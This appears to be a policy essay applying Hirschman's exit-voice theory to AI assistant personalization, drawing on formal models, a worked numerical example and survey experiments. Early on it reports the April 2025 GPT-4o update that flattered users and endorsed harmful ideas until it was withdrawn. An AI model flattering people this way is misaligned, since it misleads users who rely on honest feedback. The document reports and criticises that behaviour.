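# Personalization as exit and its effect on collective control over AI behavior

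## Exit, voice and the layers of AI behavior

Companies give AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a default behavior and let each user change part of it. Personalization means adapting an assistant to one user through settings, written instructions, memory or training. It lets people who dislike the default escape it without anyone else's agreement. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that easy exit can weaken the pressure to fix whatever people are leaving. By the same reasoning, users who have fixed an assistant for themselves may stop asking the company to fix it for everyone.

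In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the assistant began to praise almost any idea a user put to it, even harmful ones, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). A user who disliked the flattery could write an instruction telling ChatGPT to stop, which would change only that user's answers. The user could also complain, to the company or in public, and press for a change that would reach everybody. Concern spread among users, AI experts and former executives, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* offered both individual and collective remedies. It pointed users to custom instructions and promised a choice of personalities, and it also mentioned "democratic feedback" on the default.

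Users have since gained more ways to adjust ChatGPT for themselves. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* told readers who found the chatbot sycophantic that they could "now do something about it" through a menu. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that turning warmth down makes the tone more emotionally neutral without changing the answer's length or completeness. That probably would not have fixed the flattery of April 2025, because an assistant can endorse a terrible business plan in a neutral tone.

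### Hirschman's scheme

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman described two responses to a service that is getting worse. Exit means leaving, as when customers stop buying or members quit. Voice is any attempt "to change, rather than to escape from, an objectionable state of affairs" (quoted by the economist Susan Helper), such as a letter to the manager, a vote or a protest march. For AI, it helps to separate individual voice, a complaint about one's own case ("stop flattering me"), from collective voice, which aims to change how the service works for everyone and usually involves other people.

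The theory grew out of Hirschman's attempt to explain why Nigeria's state railway did so badly against trucks, even on long, heavy hauls where a railway should have the advantage, such as carrying peanuts some 800 miles from the north of the country to ports. He thought that competition from trucks had reduced the pressure on the railway to improve, contrary to the usual expectation, because shippers whom the railway let down could hire a truck instead. The shippers most likely to complain switched first, and then had no reason to fight for a better railway. Their departure cost the railway revenue, but the state treasury could cover the loss, so the railway's managers had little cause for alarm.

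So two things had to go wrong together. The loudest critics left, and their leaving did not hurt. Had the railway been an ordinary firm facing bankruptcy, lost revenue might have forced an improvement with no complaints at all. (Hirschman offered this as an interpretation of what he had observed. He did not count complaints before and after the trucks arrived, so the example establishes a mechanism and leaves open how common it is.)

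Loyalty is an attachment to a provider that delays exit and can encourage voice. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020), a study of online communities, quotes Hirschman's phrase that loyalty "holds exit at bay and activates voice". *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026), however, describes the typical understanding of loyalty as the absence of both exit and voice, which is close to silence. Hirschman's sense fits AI assistants better, since someone attached to an assistant has a reason to stay and protest a bad update.

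In the scheme, exit does not always work against voice. *Exit and voice*, a dictionary entry by Hirschman (2008), describes the two as responses that do not exclude each other. A boycott combines them, because people leave, say why, and name the terms on which they will come back.

### Bounds, shared defaults and user settings

An assistant's behavior has three layers, and how much a user can escape by personalizing depends on the layer. The bottom layer is the bounds, which no user setting can override. The middle layer is the shared default, which users get unless they change it. The top layer is the user's own settings.

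OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, sets out the lower two layers as the company intends them, separating root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives examples. The model should refuse to help make a bomb, whatever the user's instructions. It should generally agree to a request for a roast, although by default it avoids abuse. Some defaults are harder to change than others. Tone and style can shift with the context of a conversation, while truthfulness and objectivity should give way only to an explicit instruction, so that they do not "quietly drift". OpenAI also treats avoiding sycophancy as a default, so users can change it, but those who keep the default settings depend on the company to get it right.

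Claude's memory feature has all three layers. By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. A user can allow it to store these, but even then, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude will not store government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status.

Companies write both the bounds and the defaults, within any limits set by law. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the *Model Spec*, and a group from across the company's departments approves the final text. The company accepts outside comments and has consulted the public on defaults, but it makes the final decision itself. Developers, the businesses that build products on a model, can reset many defaults for their customers, which is one reason some people who deal with an AI system have no settings to change. Users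 control only the top layer. According to OpenAI's help page *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*, choosing a different personality for ChatGPT does not change the safety rules it follows.

Collective governance would mean setting the defaults and bounds through a process in which the affected public has a say, such as law, public consultation or a citizens' panel. This is different from adding up what users individually like, as the GPT-4o episode shows. The update made the model flattering, though nobody at OpenAI had written a policy of flattery. The company trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and by its own account it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in preparing the update. Users' individual ratings went into a default that many of the same public then objected to. Each rating was an individual voice of a sort, but nobody asked the raters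 what the assistant should be like for everybody.

### What users could change in late 2026

Style settings are the simplest way to personalize an AI. ChatGPT users can keep the default personality or pick one of six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. A user tired of flattery can switch to Candid, which offers "honest feedback". Users can also set warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists separately to More, Default or Less. Claude has styles too, including ones that users build from samples of their own writing.

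Written instructions let users change more, because they can ask for anything the bounds allow. ChatGPT has custom instructions, and Gemini users can also write their own. Claude accepts instructions for a whole account or a single project, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*.

Memory personalizes an assistant with much less effort. Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans and adds topics during a conversation, and users can read, edit or delete what it holds. Gemini draws on past chats and, if the user connects them, on Google services such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube. Users can turn this off for a single chat, according to Google's help pages. Memory is an unusual kind of exit, if it is one at all, because the assistant drifts from the shared default without the user deciding to leave it.

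Personal agents are the newest means of personalization. OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026. Users give a dot a goal, connect the apps it needs and define what it may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide, promising in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they "get things done your way". Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that they compete with Meta's agent, Muse. With agents, personalization covers what an assistant does as well as how it talks. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot helps rearrange the shifts of volunteers at an event, who did not choose its settings.

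The companies say they offer personalization because users' needs vary. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo introduced a set of presets by writing that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs". That is surely right about emoji but much less clear for flattery, since the complaint in 2025 was that the flattering default was bad for people, including those who enjoyed it.

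### How far each exit goes

Users who dislike a default have three ways to leave it. From the shortest departure to the longest, they are:

1. Changing a setting. The user leaves one behavior and keeps the account, the model and the company. Holding on to an older model belongs here too. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, paying users could keep the previous one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).
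2. Changing provider. The user leaves one company's defaults and bounds and accepts another's. This is exit as Hirschman described it, and the old provider loses a customer.
3. Running a model with downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Someone who has a copy can run it without the developer, who can no longer alter that copy's behavior. The user can also retrain it, even to remove its refusals, so this exit can escape the bounds as well as the default. It takes hardware and skill that most users of assistants do not have.

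Frey and Schneider describe something close to the third case in open-source software, where a dissatisfied user can copy an entire program with a single command and develop it separately. They add that persuading others to move to the copy may be hard. A person can therefore escape a default completely without changing it for anyone else.

Personalization as exit means changing a setting to escape a default while remaining a user of the service. This is unusual by Hirschman's standards because the company loses no revenue. When a shipper in his example moved to trucks, the railway did lose revenue, and it could ignore the loss only because the state treasury covered it. A ChatGPT user who turns the warmth down keeps subscribing to the service and using it. Frey and Schneider noticed a similar pattern on social media, where platforms "tame the business consequences of user exit". A user who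 leaves one community in disgust usually stays on the platform, which may even gain because the departure sharpens the profile it sells to advertisers.

Personalization may also make it harder to change provider later, because a new assistant lacks what the old one has learned about the user's projects and relatives. In *Make the switch* (2026), Google's Maryam Sanglaji conceded that starting over with an assistant that does not know you "can feel daunting", and announced tools for importing memories and chat histories from rival products. The tools began to reach British users in late April, according to PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* (2026). They make leaving easier, but users whose settings already work have less reason to leave.

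In principle, personalization gives a company better information than the kind of exit Hirschman studied. The railway's managers could see that freight had gone but had to guess why, whereas a company that offers a warmth menu can count how many people chose Less. A company that wanted to improve its default could use that information, but it faces no financial penalty for ignoring it.

### Wanting, acting and getting a response

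Arguments about personalization and public control tend to conflate three questions: whether people want collective governance of AI, whether they do anything to get it, and whether companies respond when they do. The answers can differ. For example, a shipper in Kano could have wanted a better railway and said so when asked, but never written a letter about it.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarizes Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, a standard explanation for why people who want a change don't act to bring it about. A better default is a collective good because everyone gets it, including people who did nothing to help. In a large group, each person's share of the benefit is small compared with the effort of contributing, so a self-interested person leaves the work to others. With hundreds of millions of users, this incentive exists even before anyone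 personalizes their settings. Low participation alone is therefore not evidence that personalization is the cause. Testing for that effect requires comparing people who have the setting with similar people who don't.

Personalization could weaken collective control at any of the three points. Users might stop wanting a common rule because the problem feels solved. They might still want one but no longer feel the daily irritation that makes people write, organize or vote. Or they might complain as much as ever, and the company might respond by directing them to the personalization options.

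Frey and Schneider distinguish affective voice, such as a debate, which tries to persuade whoever holds power, from effective voice, such as a vote, which binds them. The protests over GPT-4o worked quickly, but they were affective because OpenAI could have ignored them. In May 2026, OpenAI cut "gratuitous" emoji from ChatGPT's default for everyone, even though users could already ask for fewer, as Axios reported. Little was at stake, so this is thin evidence against the bleakest view of what settings do, but it shows that a company may still change a default after users have a setting for it.

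People who can escape a bad default by changing their own settings may put less collective pressure on companies to improve it. If so, the weakening could occur in what people want, what they do, or how companies respond. No study appears to have measured this directly for AI. Related work includes formal theory about when exit weakens voice, and experiments on choice, complaint and personalized AI. There are also long records of people who could leave shared services in schools, health care and drinking water. Online platforms have offered personal controls alongside common rules for years, and AI companies have a short record of doing so. These comparisons are imperfect in different ways, and an important difference is whether the provider loses money when someone leaves. A patient who changes practice may take funding along, whereas a household that switches to bottled water usually keeps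 paying its water bill. A ChatGPT subscriber who turns the warmth down is much more like that household.

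## What theory predicts when users can change their own settings

Hirschman drew two opposing predictions from the fact that people can leave. The first is that exit replaces voice, as on the Nigerian railway, where the shippers most likely to complain were the first to switch to trucks. The second is that the possibility of exit makes voice more effective. A manager will read a complaint about late deliveries more carefully if the sender can take the business elsewhere.

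Personalization may well reduce complaints without giving the remaining ones more force. A user who threatens to turn down the assistant's warmth unless the company fixes its flattery has little leverage, because they will keep subscribing even if they carry out the threat. Settings might even remove the threat of cancellation, since someone annoyed enough to cancel can now adjust the assistant and stay, so the company loses fewer subscribers.

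### Two models of leaving and complaining

Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, reconciles the two predictions by treating exit and voice as parts of a bargaining game. An organization's leadership and its identical members disagree about a policy x between 0 and 1. Members get x and the leadership gets 1 − x. If the members leave, they get m and the leadership gets k. Gehlbach assumes that m + k < 1, so leaving reduces the total payoff, and there is always some policy that both sides prefer to a break.

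Members first decide whether to organize, which lowers their payoff by w. If they do, they bargain with the leadership, and the two sides evenly split whatever they save by avoiding a break. If they don't, the leadership makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Members then stay or leave.

Unorganized members get an offer of exactly m. Anything less would drive them out, and the leadership has no reason to offer more. Organized members get m plus half of what the two sides save, which comes to (1 + m − k)/2. Organizing is therefore worthwhile only if

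w < (1 − m − k)/2

If m and k are both 0.2 and organizing costs 0.25, organized members get 0.5 and unorganized members get 0.2. The gain of 0.3 exceeds the cost, so members organize. If leaving becomes more attractive and m rises to 0.4, organized members would get 0.6, which is the added force that Hirschman predicted. But unorganized members would now get 0.4, so organizing would gain them only 0.2, less than it costs, and they stay quiet. In Gehlbach's terms, exit and voice are complements once members have organized, but substitutes while they are deciding whether to organize.

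The members in this example lose nothing by going quiet. Before, they got 0.5 minus 0.25 for the effort of organizing, a net of 0.25. Now they get 0.4 without organizing, because the leadership has to match what they could get elsewhere. Users may therefore be quiet because a company has already accommodated them, so counts of complaints and departures mean little without looking at the resulting policy.

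Members do worse when the leadership does not mind losing them. If m stays at 0.2 and k rises to 0.5, organized members would get only 0.35, a gain of 0.15, so again nobody organizes, but this time they are left with 0.2. Gehlbach gives the example of Russian workers in the 1990s, who often quietly put up with long pay delays. The employers who fell behind on wages tended to dominate the local labor market. They had little to fear from workers quitting, so workers could expect little from bargaining.

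Personalization raises both m and k. A good setting raises m, and k comes close to what the company would get if everyone accepted the default, because users who change a setting keep paying. If m is 0.6 and k is 0.9, their sum exceeds 1 and Gehlbach's assumption fails. No policy could then give both sides as much as they get when the company keeps its default and users adjust it, so the two sides have nothing to bargain over and users have no reason to organize.

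If all users were alike, that would not be a problem, because everyone would have the 0.6. It becomes a problem when a setting helps some people less than others, which a model with identical members cannot represent. Gehlbach acknowledges this limit and illustrates it with East Germany, where the regime encouraged some of its loudest opponents to emigrate while keeping dissent risky for everyone who stayed.

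The model also suggests a motive for offering settings. Leaders in it always gain by making it harder to organize, but easier exit cuts both ways for them, since it makes organizing less likely and also forces them to offer more. With settings, most of the second effect disappears. (A motive is not evidence that any company acted on it, and companies also have the ordinary motive of pleasing their customers.)

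Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, reach a starker result with a different game, in which citizens who stay "loyal" do so because they are powerless. A government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, who can leave, put up with the loss or complain. Leaving is worth E to the citizen, and putting up with the loss is worth 0. The government values the citizen's continued presence at L. If it gives in to a complaint, it returns the 1 and keeps L. If it ignores the complaint, it gets 1 if the citizen leaves and 1 + L if the citizen stays. So it gives in only when the citizen would otherwise leave (E is above 0) and is worth more to it than what it took (L is above 1).

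If the citizen is instead a ChatGPT user for whom leaving means changing a setting, the user remains a customer whether or not they change it. Ignoring the complaint therefore always brings the company 1 + L, while giving in brings only L. Ignoring it pays more however large L is, so the company never gives in.

This can't be quite right, because companies do give in. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in about a week. Both games leave out the possibility that complaints work by informing the company. They assume that everyone knows what everyone else wants, and that any gain on policy for one side is a loss for the other. Real companies often don't know how a default affects people, and they may want a better one too.

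Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay that shares its title with his book, defends voice because it can tell a provider more than exit does. In one of his examples, demand for day care had grown before anyone knew how to do it well, so a parent who explained what was wrong taught the provider far more than one who silently took the child away. A provider may not even notice silent departures if its rivals' unhappy customers arrive as fast as its own leave. AI assistants look similar, since nobody has long experience of how much an assistant should praise its users. A company can learn more from one detailed complaint than from the number of people who set warmth to Less.

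### Matters of taste and matters of public interest

The same essay may contain the best objection to the worry about personalization. Hirschman expected people's reactions to depend on what had gone wrong. They buy something else if a food starts to taste worse or a car is ugly, but they speak up if the food turns out to be a health hazard or the car is unsafe. Where the public interest is at stake, some people come to find taking part rewarding, so the effort that normally discourages voice no longer deters them.

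His evidence came from shareholders. Investors unhappy with a company's management had long followed the Wall Street rule of selling their stock. But around 1970, when the issue was pollution or racial discrimination, large American universities generally decided to keep their shares and press management to change.

If that carries over, users might resolve complaints about emoji through settings and still press for change on serious matters, provided they recognize which matters are serious. That can be difficult. An assistant that endorses a user's delusions can seem merely pleasant to that user, and a menu labeled "warmth" presents the problem as one of taste. Users also cannot easily compare what each of them sees, which makes such problems harder to notice.

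### Loyalty and attachment to an assistant

Hirschman used loyalty to explain why some people stay and fight when they could leave. Barry (1974), in *Review Article*, dismissed the concept as an ad hoc "equation-filler" that could account for almost any outcome. Gehlbach makes it more precise by showing that loyalty may act as an exit tax, which makes leaving more painful, or as a voice subsidy, which makes organizing easier. An exit tax pushes members toward organizing but leaves them worse off, because the leadership can offer less to people who find it hard to leave. A voice subsidy makes members better off if they organize and has no effect if they don't.

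An assistant that remembers someone's projects and relatives makes it harder for that person to change provider, but it doesn't help them find other dissatisfied users. Hirschman's essay still gives some reason to expect more voice. A firm that has spent time and money teaching a supplier its requirements would rather argue with that supplier than train a new one, and a user who has spent a year correcting an assistant is in much the same position. But the firm argues about its own orders, and the user would most naturally ask for a fix to their own assistant, which a setting provides without any argument.

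Barry also objected that Hirschman treated leaving and speaking up as a single decision, when people can do both or neither. This distinction matters more for settings than it did for railways. An East German who emigrated was no longer there to march, but a user who turns the warmth down is still a customer, still knows the product and can still write to OpenAI. If such users complain less after changing their settings, the most likely reason is that they no longer care enough to write.

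### Three exits, three voices

These predictions are hard to test partly because "exit" and "voice" each cover several different acts. Dowding and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, reviewed three decades of research and found the results somewhat disappointing, given how perceptive the original idea was. They attributed this to the scheme being more complicated than it looks.

Dowding and John's *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework* distinguishes three kinds of exit from public services: moving house, switching from a public provider to a private one, and switching between public providers. It also distinguishes three kinds of voice: private complaint, voting and collective action.

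Personalization seems best counted as a fourth kind of exit, a smaller move than the other three, because it fits none of them exactly. It is closest to changing public provider, which is internal exit. A patient who moves to another NHS practice remains in the NHS, much as a user who picks a new personality for ChatGPT remains with OpenAI. Financially, though, it is more like going private, since parents who pay for a private school still pay the taxes that fund public ones.

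The three forms of voice are easier to apply to AI. A message to customer support is a private complaint, and a campaign or an open letter is collective action. Voting has no counterpart inside an AI company, but users can vote for lawmakers who regulate AI companies.

Personalization should displace private complaint most, because both aim to fix one's own case. The two can even use the same words. "Stop flattering me" is voice when a user sends it to the company and exit when the user types it into custom instructions, where no employee need ever read it. If private complaint were all that settings displaced, collective control might suffer little. Still, private complaints are one way in which a company finds out that something is wrong, and people who have complained alone may be easier to recruit for a campaign. (In Dowding and John's own survey, people locked into a service were more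 likely to complain than people with alternatives.)

### A worked example

In an invented example, an assistant has 100 users, and its default harms 40 of them by 1 unit each, 40 by 4 units each and 20 by 8 units each. Complaining takes effort equivalent to 3 units of harm. Users expect complaining to work, and the company will change the default if it receives 30 complaints.

Without settings, everyone who stands to lose more than 3 complains. The company receives 60 complaints and fixes the default, so nobody suffers from it any longer. The only loss is the effort of complaining, which is 60 times 3, or 180.

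Suppose the company adds a setting. Users lose 2 units finding and adjusting it, but it removes the whole original loss for everyone except the badly affected users, who still lose 4. The moderately affected users adjust the setting, since they would lose 3 without it. The mildly affected users do nothing, since they lose only 1 without it. The badly affected users would lose 6 in total with the setting, so they prefer to complain, which loses them 3. But there are only 20 of them, too few to change the default, so they then adjust the setting too and lose 9 each. The total loss is 300, made up of 40 for the mildly affected users, 80 for the moderately affected and 180 for the badly affected.

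Everyone in the example acts sensibly. The moderately affected users are each 1 unit better off with the setting than without it. But because they stop complaining, each mildly affected user ends up 1 unit worse off and each badly affected user 6 units worse off.

In the railway case, the people who cared most left first, but here the people with the most at stake are the last to stop complaining, because the setting works poorly for them. They lose allies as others stop before them. Which pattern is more realistic depends on whether a setting works for the people who need it most.

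The result is easy to reverse. Suppose the new default suits everybody else but leaves each mildly affected user 5 units worse off. Fixing the default then produces a total loss of 380, with 180 from complaints and 200 from the new default, which is worse than the 300 under personalization. The two totals are equal when the new default leaves each mildly affected user 3 units worse off.

The table gives the cost to each person under these assumptions and some others.

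| Case | Mildly affected (40 users) | Moderately affected (40 users) | Badly affected (20 users) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No setting; complaints succeed | 0 | 3 | 3 | 180 |
| Setting; too few complaints | 1 | 2 | 9 | 300 |
| No setting; complaints succeed, but the new default hurts mildly affected users | 5 | 3 | 3 | 380 |
| Setting that works fully for everyone | 1 | 2 | 2 | 160 |
| No setting; nobody complains | 1 | 4 | 8 | 360 |
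| Setting; nobody complains | 1 | 2 | 6 | 240 |
| Setting; company counts its use as a complaint | 0 | 2 | 3 | 140 |

The answer depends mainly on how much users disagree about what the default should be and on how much harm settings cannot remove. If the setting worked fully for the badly affected users too, the total would be 160, which is lower than the total for fixing the default through complaints. That assumption is probably close to the truth for tone and formatting, but it is much less plausible for an assistant's accuracy or its effect on people who aren't using it.

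The example also assumes that complaint would have worked. That is optimistic, because only 30 complaints are needed and each of the 60 complainers would do better to let the others complain. If everyone reasons that way and nobody complains, users lose 360 under the default but only 240 if they can change the setting, so settings leave users better off when complaint would have failed anyway.

The outcome also depends on what the company counts as a complaint. If it counted each use of the setting as one, it would record 60 objections and fix the default, at a total cost of 140, the lowest in the table. A company that records how people use its menus could already do this. It would need to interpret the counts carefully, because people change settings for many reasons, and 40 people liking short answers is not evidence that everyone should get them.

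Complaints can also fail to show who a change would hurt. In the case where the new default hurts the mildly affected users, they have no reason to complain while the old one lasts, so a company that only counts complaints would make the change and then discover 40 new objectors. Asking all 100 users beforehand would reveal this. It might also lead to a better answer, which is to change the default but keep a setting for anyone who preferred the old behavior. If switching back is a burden of 2 for each mildly affected user, the total falls from 380 to 260. Settings can therefore complement a well-chosen default, but the worry is that having the setting removes the pressure that would have improved the default.

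### The case for letting users decide

Some researchers doubt that a well-chosen default is possible. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that there is no neutral way to combine many people's preferences into one standard. Companies commonly train a model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, which they reduce to a single score. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, the model learns to be direct, and the 40% get an assistant that suits them badly. Someone in the minority on length, formality and detail gets answers that suit them badly in all three ways.

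The theoretical backing is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. He proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can always meet all four of a set of modest-looking conditions. The group ranking must be consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. No single person may dictate the result. And the group's choice between A and B must depend only on how people rank those two.

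Majority voting shows how the trouble arises. Suppose three users rank brief, balanced and thorough answers:

- Ana prefers brief, then balanced, then thorough.
- Ben prefers balanced, then thorough, then brief.
- Chloe prefers thorough, then brief, then balanced.

Two of the three users prefer brief to balanced, two prefer balanced to thorough, and two prefer thorough to brief. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the company picks, two of the three users would prefer the same alternative.

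Gârbacea uses the theorem only as conceptual motivation, since training a model on a continuous score differs from ranking a few options. Gârbacea concludes from it that every method of aggregation involves a choice of values. That seems right, and it is a fair criticism of companies that treat disagreement among raters as noise.

Shared defaults may still be workable, since legislatures face the same theorem and still pass laws. The circle also depends on Chloe preferring both extremes to the middle. If everyone had a favorite length and liked answers less the further they were from it, the median user's favorite would beat any other length in a majority vote. Preferences about a single setting, such as warmth, may often work like this. Preferences on questions with several dimensions, such as how an assistant should discuss abortion, often don't, and then the choice of procedure affects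 the result.

Gârbacea also describes personalization as a Pareto improvement, in which users with minority tastes get better service and nobody is worse off. This holds as long as the default would be the same without settings. In the worked example it would not be, because the setting prevents an improvement to the default that the mildly affected users would have enjoyed without any effort.

The argument from autonomy, which does not depend on any theorem, is that adults have a claim to decide how a tool they use all day should talk to them. At present, the alternative is often a decision in which the public has no part. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which companies shape a model for everyone using the ratings of typically fewer than 100 people. In one dataset it cites, five contractors supplied half the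 data. Letting users choose for themselves looks rather democratic by comparison.

The claim is strongest when people choose deliberately. *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, a report from ITIF, a think tank, favors personalization and contrasts the years when people arranged their own Yahoo homepages and bought ringtones with later services that inferred what people wanted from their behavior. An assistant's memory mostly works like those later services. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) state that they do not assume users would endorse the result on reflection, particularly when the system learns from implicit signals. Gârbacea concedes that an assistant that fits someone's present values too comfortably may remove the friction that leads people to revise them.

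Choosing settings also takes more work for some people than for others. Kirk and colleagues note that minority communities may need to change more of a standard model's behavior, so the burden of adapting it would fall on them. The worked example assumes that the setting places the same burden of 2 units on everyone. If the burden were 4 units for the badly affected users, personalization would look worse still.

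The 2024 paper lists "democratisation and participation" among the benefits of personalization, because more people would influence how a model behaves. But each person would influence only their own copy. That is a real gain, though it gives users no say over behavior that is set for everyone.

ITIF recommends letting users take their profiles from one service to another, so that personalization does not lock them in. A user who could move a year of settings and memories to a competitor could credibly threaten to leave. In Gehlbach's terms, k would fall because the company would again have something to lose.

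### Who sets the bounds

Almost nobody in this debate wants personalization without limits. Kirk and colleagues proposed in 2023 to divide decisions about a model's behavior into three tiers:

1. Immutable restrictions cover output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence. The company that provides the model must implement them.
2. Optional restrictions and requirements reflect the values of whoever provides the model or builds an application on it. A provider might forbid hateful jokes, or require several viewpoints on whether to legalize cannabis.
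3. Tailored requirements are the user's own preferences.

A choice at a lower tier cannot override a rule at a higher one. The 2024 version keeps this structure and describes users as free to adapt the model within the limits set by law and company policy.

This is a sensible answer to the fear that personalization means anything goes. Gârbacea, arguing from the other side, reaches a similar position. Users would choose style and tone, value-laden topics would get extra safeguards, and everyone would have the same standard for factual accuracy and harm to third parties. Both sides therefore need somebody to make binding decisions on behalf of people who disagree. If there is no neutral way to combine those people's views into defaults, there is no neutral way to combine them into bounds either. Gârbacea replies that open deliberation and a right to contest the rules can make bounds legitimate,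 as they do for laws. That is a good reply, but it applies equally well to defaults.

The framework is less clear about who should decide. Lawmakers set most of the first tier, so the public has some say in it through elections. Companies set the second tier, and Kirk and colleagues expect them to draw on business ethics, community norms, strategy and profit. One developer might allow a model to take on far-right or far-left values while another permits only centrist positions. In the 2023 paper, Kirk and colleagues do not specify which principles companies should use. They assume that companies will act in good faith or that regulators will make them, and they acknowledge that anyone with the skill and computing power to run an openly released model could avoid these limits.

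Much of what people argue about falls in that second tier, because it is legal and contentious. The tiers also cover only what users may choose, not what they get by default. For the many people who never open a settings menu, the default matters more than the range of permitted choices.

Hirschman's reasoning suggests that the bounds should still attract complaints, because users cannot change them. But most of the complaints may come from users who find the bounds too strict, since they run into them directly. When a bound is too loose, the person harmed may be someone who has never used the product, such as the target of a harassing message that an assistant helped to write. A company that set its bounds by listening to its users would therefore hear mainly arguments for loosening them.

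## Experiments on choice, complaint and personalized AI

Theory alone can't settle whether an easy exit makes people complain less, but an experiment could, by giving an exit to randomly chosen people and comparing how much they complain with how much everyone else does. Nobody appears to have done this with an AI assistant's settings. The closest test involved family doctors, and others looked at climate policy and forecasting. Experiments on personalized AI also exist, but they measured other things.

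### Patients with no, one or four alternatives

In *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model*, James and John (2021) asked 1,528 British adults to imagine that their local doctors' practice, previously outstanding, had become much worse and that an independent inspector had confirmed the decline. The study randomly told about a third of respondents that they had no other practice to go to, about a third that they had one, and the rest that they had four. Respondents then rated from 0 to 10 how far they would complain alone or with other patients.

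The experiment tested Hirschman's two competing predictions. If exit replaces voice, patients with no alternative should complain most and those with four should complain least. If voice requires a credible threat to leave, patients with one alternative should complain most.

Neither pattern appeared. The number of alternatives had no detectable effect on individual or collective complaint. Patients with more alternatives didn't expect complaining to work any better, which counts against the idea that being able to leave gives people more confidence in their voice. The results also didn't depend on loyalty, which James and John measured by how long people had been with their doctor and how rarely they switched other services.

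The experiment then split respondents at random again. Half read that the practice had admitted the decline and promised to improve, and the others read that it had not responded. The response raised satisfaction by 3.30 points out of 10. Among the 1,022 people who had somewhere else to go, it lowered the intention to leave by 1.13 points. As multiples of the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary, these effects are 1.13 and 0.40. (Researchers call this measure d, and conventionally treat 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large.)

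The null result on complaint makes a large drop in people's average willingness to complain unlikely, at least in this scenario. With groups of 500, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. That is roughly half a point on the slider if answers about complaining varied about as much as answers about leaving. A smaller drop could have gone unnoticed, and it might still matter to a company that hears from only a tiny share of its users.

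James and John stress that they have not refuted Hirschman. They tested one service and one way of presenting choice, and respondents with few practices near home may not have taken the imagined alternatives seriously. Londoners seemed to react more than others, which fits that explanation, although a result in one subgroup can easily be chance. (The paper dates the survey to July 2018 and the registration of its hypotheses to that September. Registering late would be more worrying if the main result had been positive.)

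A more basic problem is that moving a slider takes none of the effort of complaining, which is what an easy exit is supposed to spare people. A hypothetical scenario can show whether having alternatives changes what people think they would do, but it is weak evidence of whether they would actually write the letter. The scenario also differs from personalized AI because a practice loses funding when a patient leaves, whereas a company doesn't lose revenue when a user changes a setting.

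The result on responses may be more relevant to AI companies. Satisfaction rose by a third of the scale even though the practice in the scenario only acknowledged the problem and promised to fix it. An AI company that answers complaints with an apology and a new menu might similarly calm its users, whether or not the default improves. This is an extrapolation, since James and John did not ask whether people would keep complaining after the response.

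### Private remedies and support for public ones

Climate policy researchers have tested a similar worry, that a cheap or private remedy reduces support for a more effective public one. They call this effect crowding out. Six experiments published in 2019 used a "nudge", a policy that steers people while leaving them free to choose. Under this nudge, the government would require power companies to enroll customers in green energy plans unless they opted out. The public remedy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

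In the first experiment, 201 Americans recruited online imagined themselves as policymakers. When they could only accept or reject the tax, 70% accepted it. When the nudge was also available, only 55% chose the tax, even though they were free to choose both. The drops were smaller in a repeat with 800 people, from 72% to 63%, and from 46% to 38% when the description emphasized the tax's cost to consumers. Neither of these smaller drops was statistically significant by the usual standard.

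The next experiment, with 802 people, checked whether respondents simply dislike adopting two policies at once. Offering the green energy nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%, but offering a nudge about retirement savings left it at 44%, so the nudge reduced support only when it addressed the same problem as the tax. The order of the questions also affected support. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, 76% supported the carbon tax when asked about it first and 59% when asked about the nudge first. Across all the environmental experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations.

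In the last experiment, telling people how little the nudge would achieve restored support for the tax. Support was 70% when people considered the tax first and 60% when they considered the nudge first, but 72% when they considered the nudge first and also read how little it would achieve. That information did not noticeably reduce support for the nudge itself. An AI company could similarly state next to a setting that the setting changes only the user's own assistant.

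Household action is a closer match for personalization than a nudge, which is still a public policy. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, ran survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. Participants who first reported what they had done to save energy at home were less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Werfel's explanation is that thinking about their own efforts makes people feel enough progress has been made.

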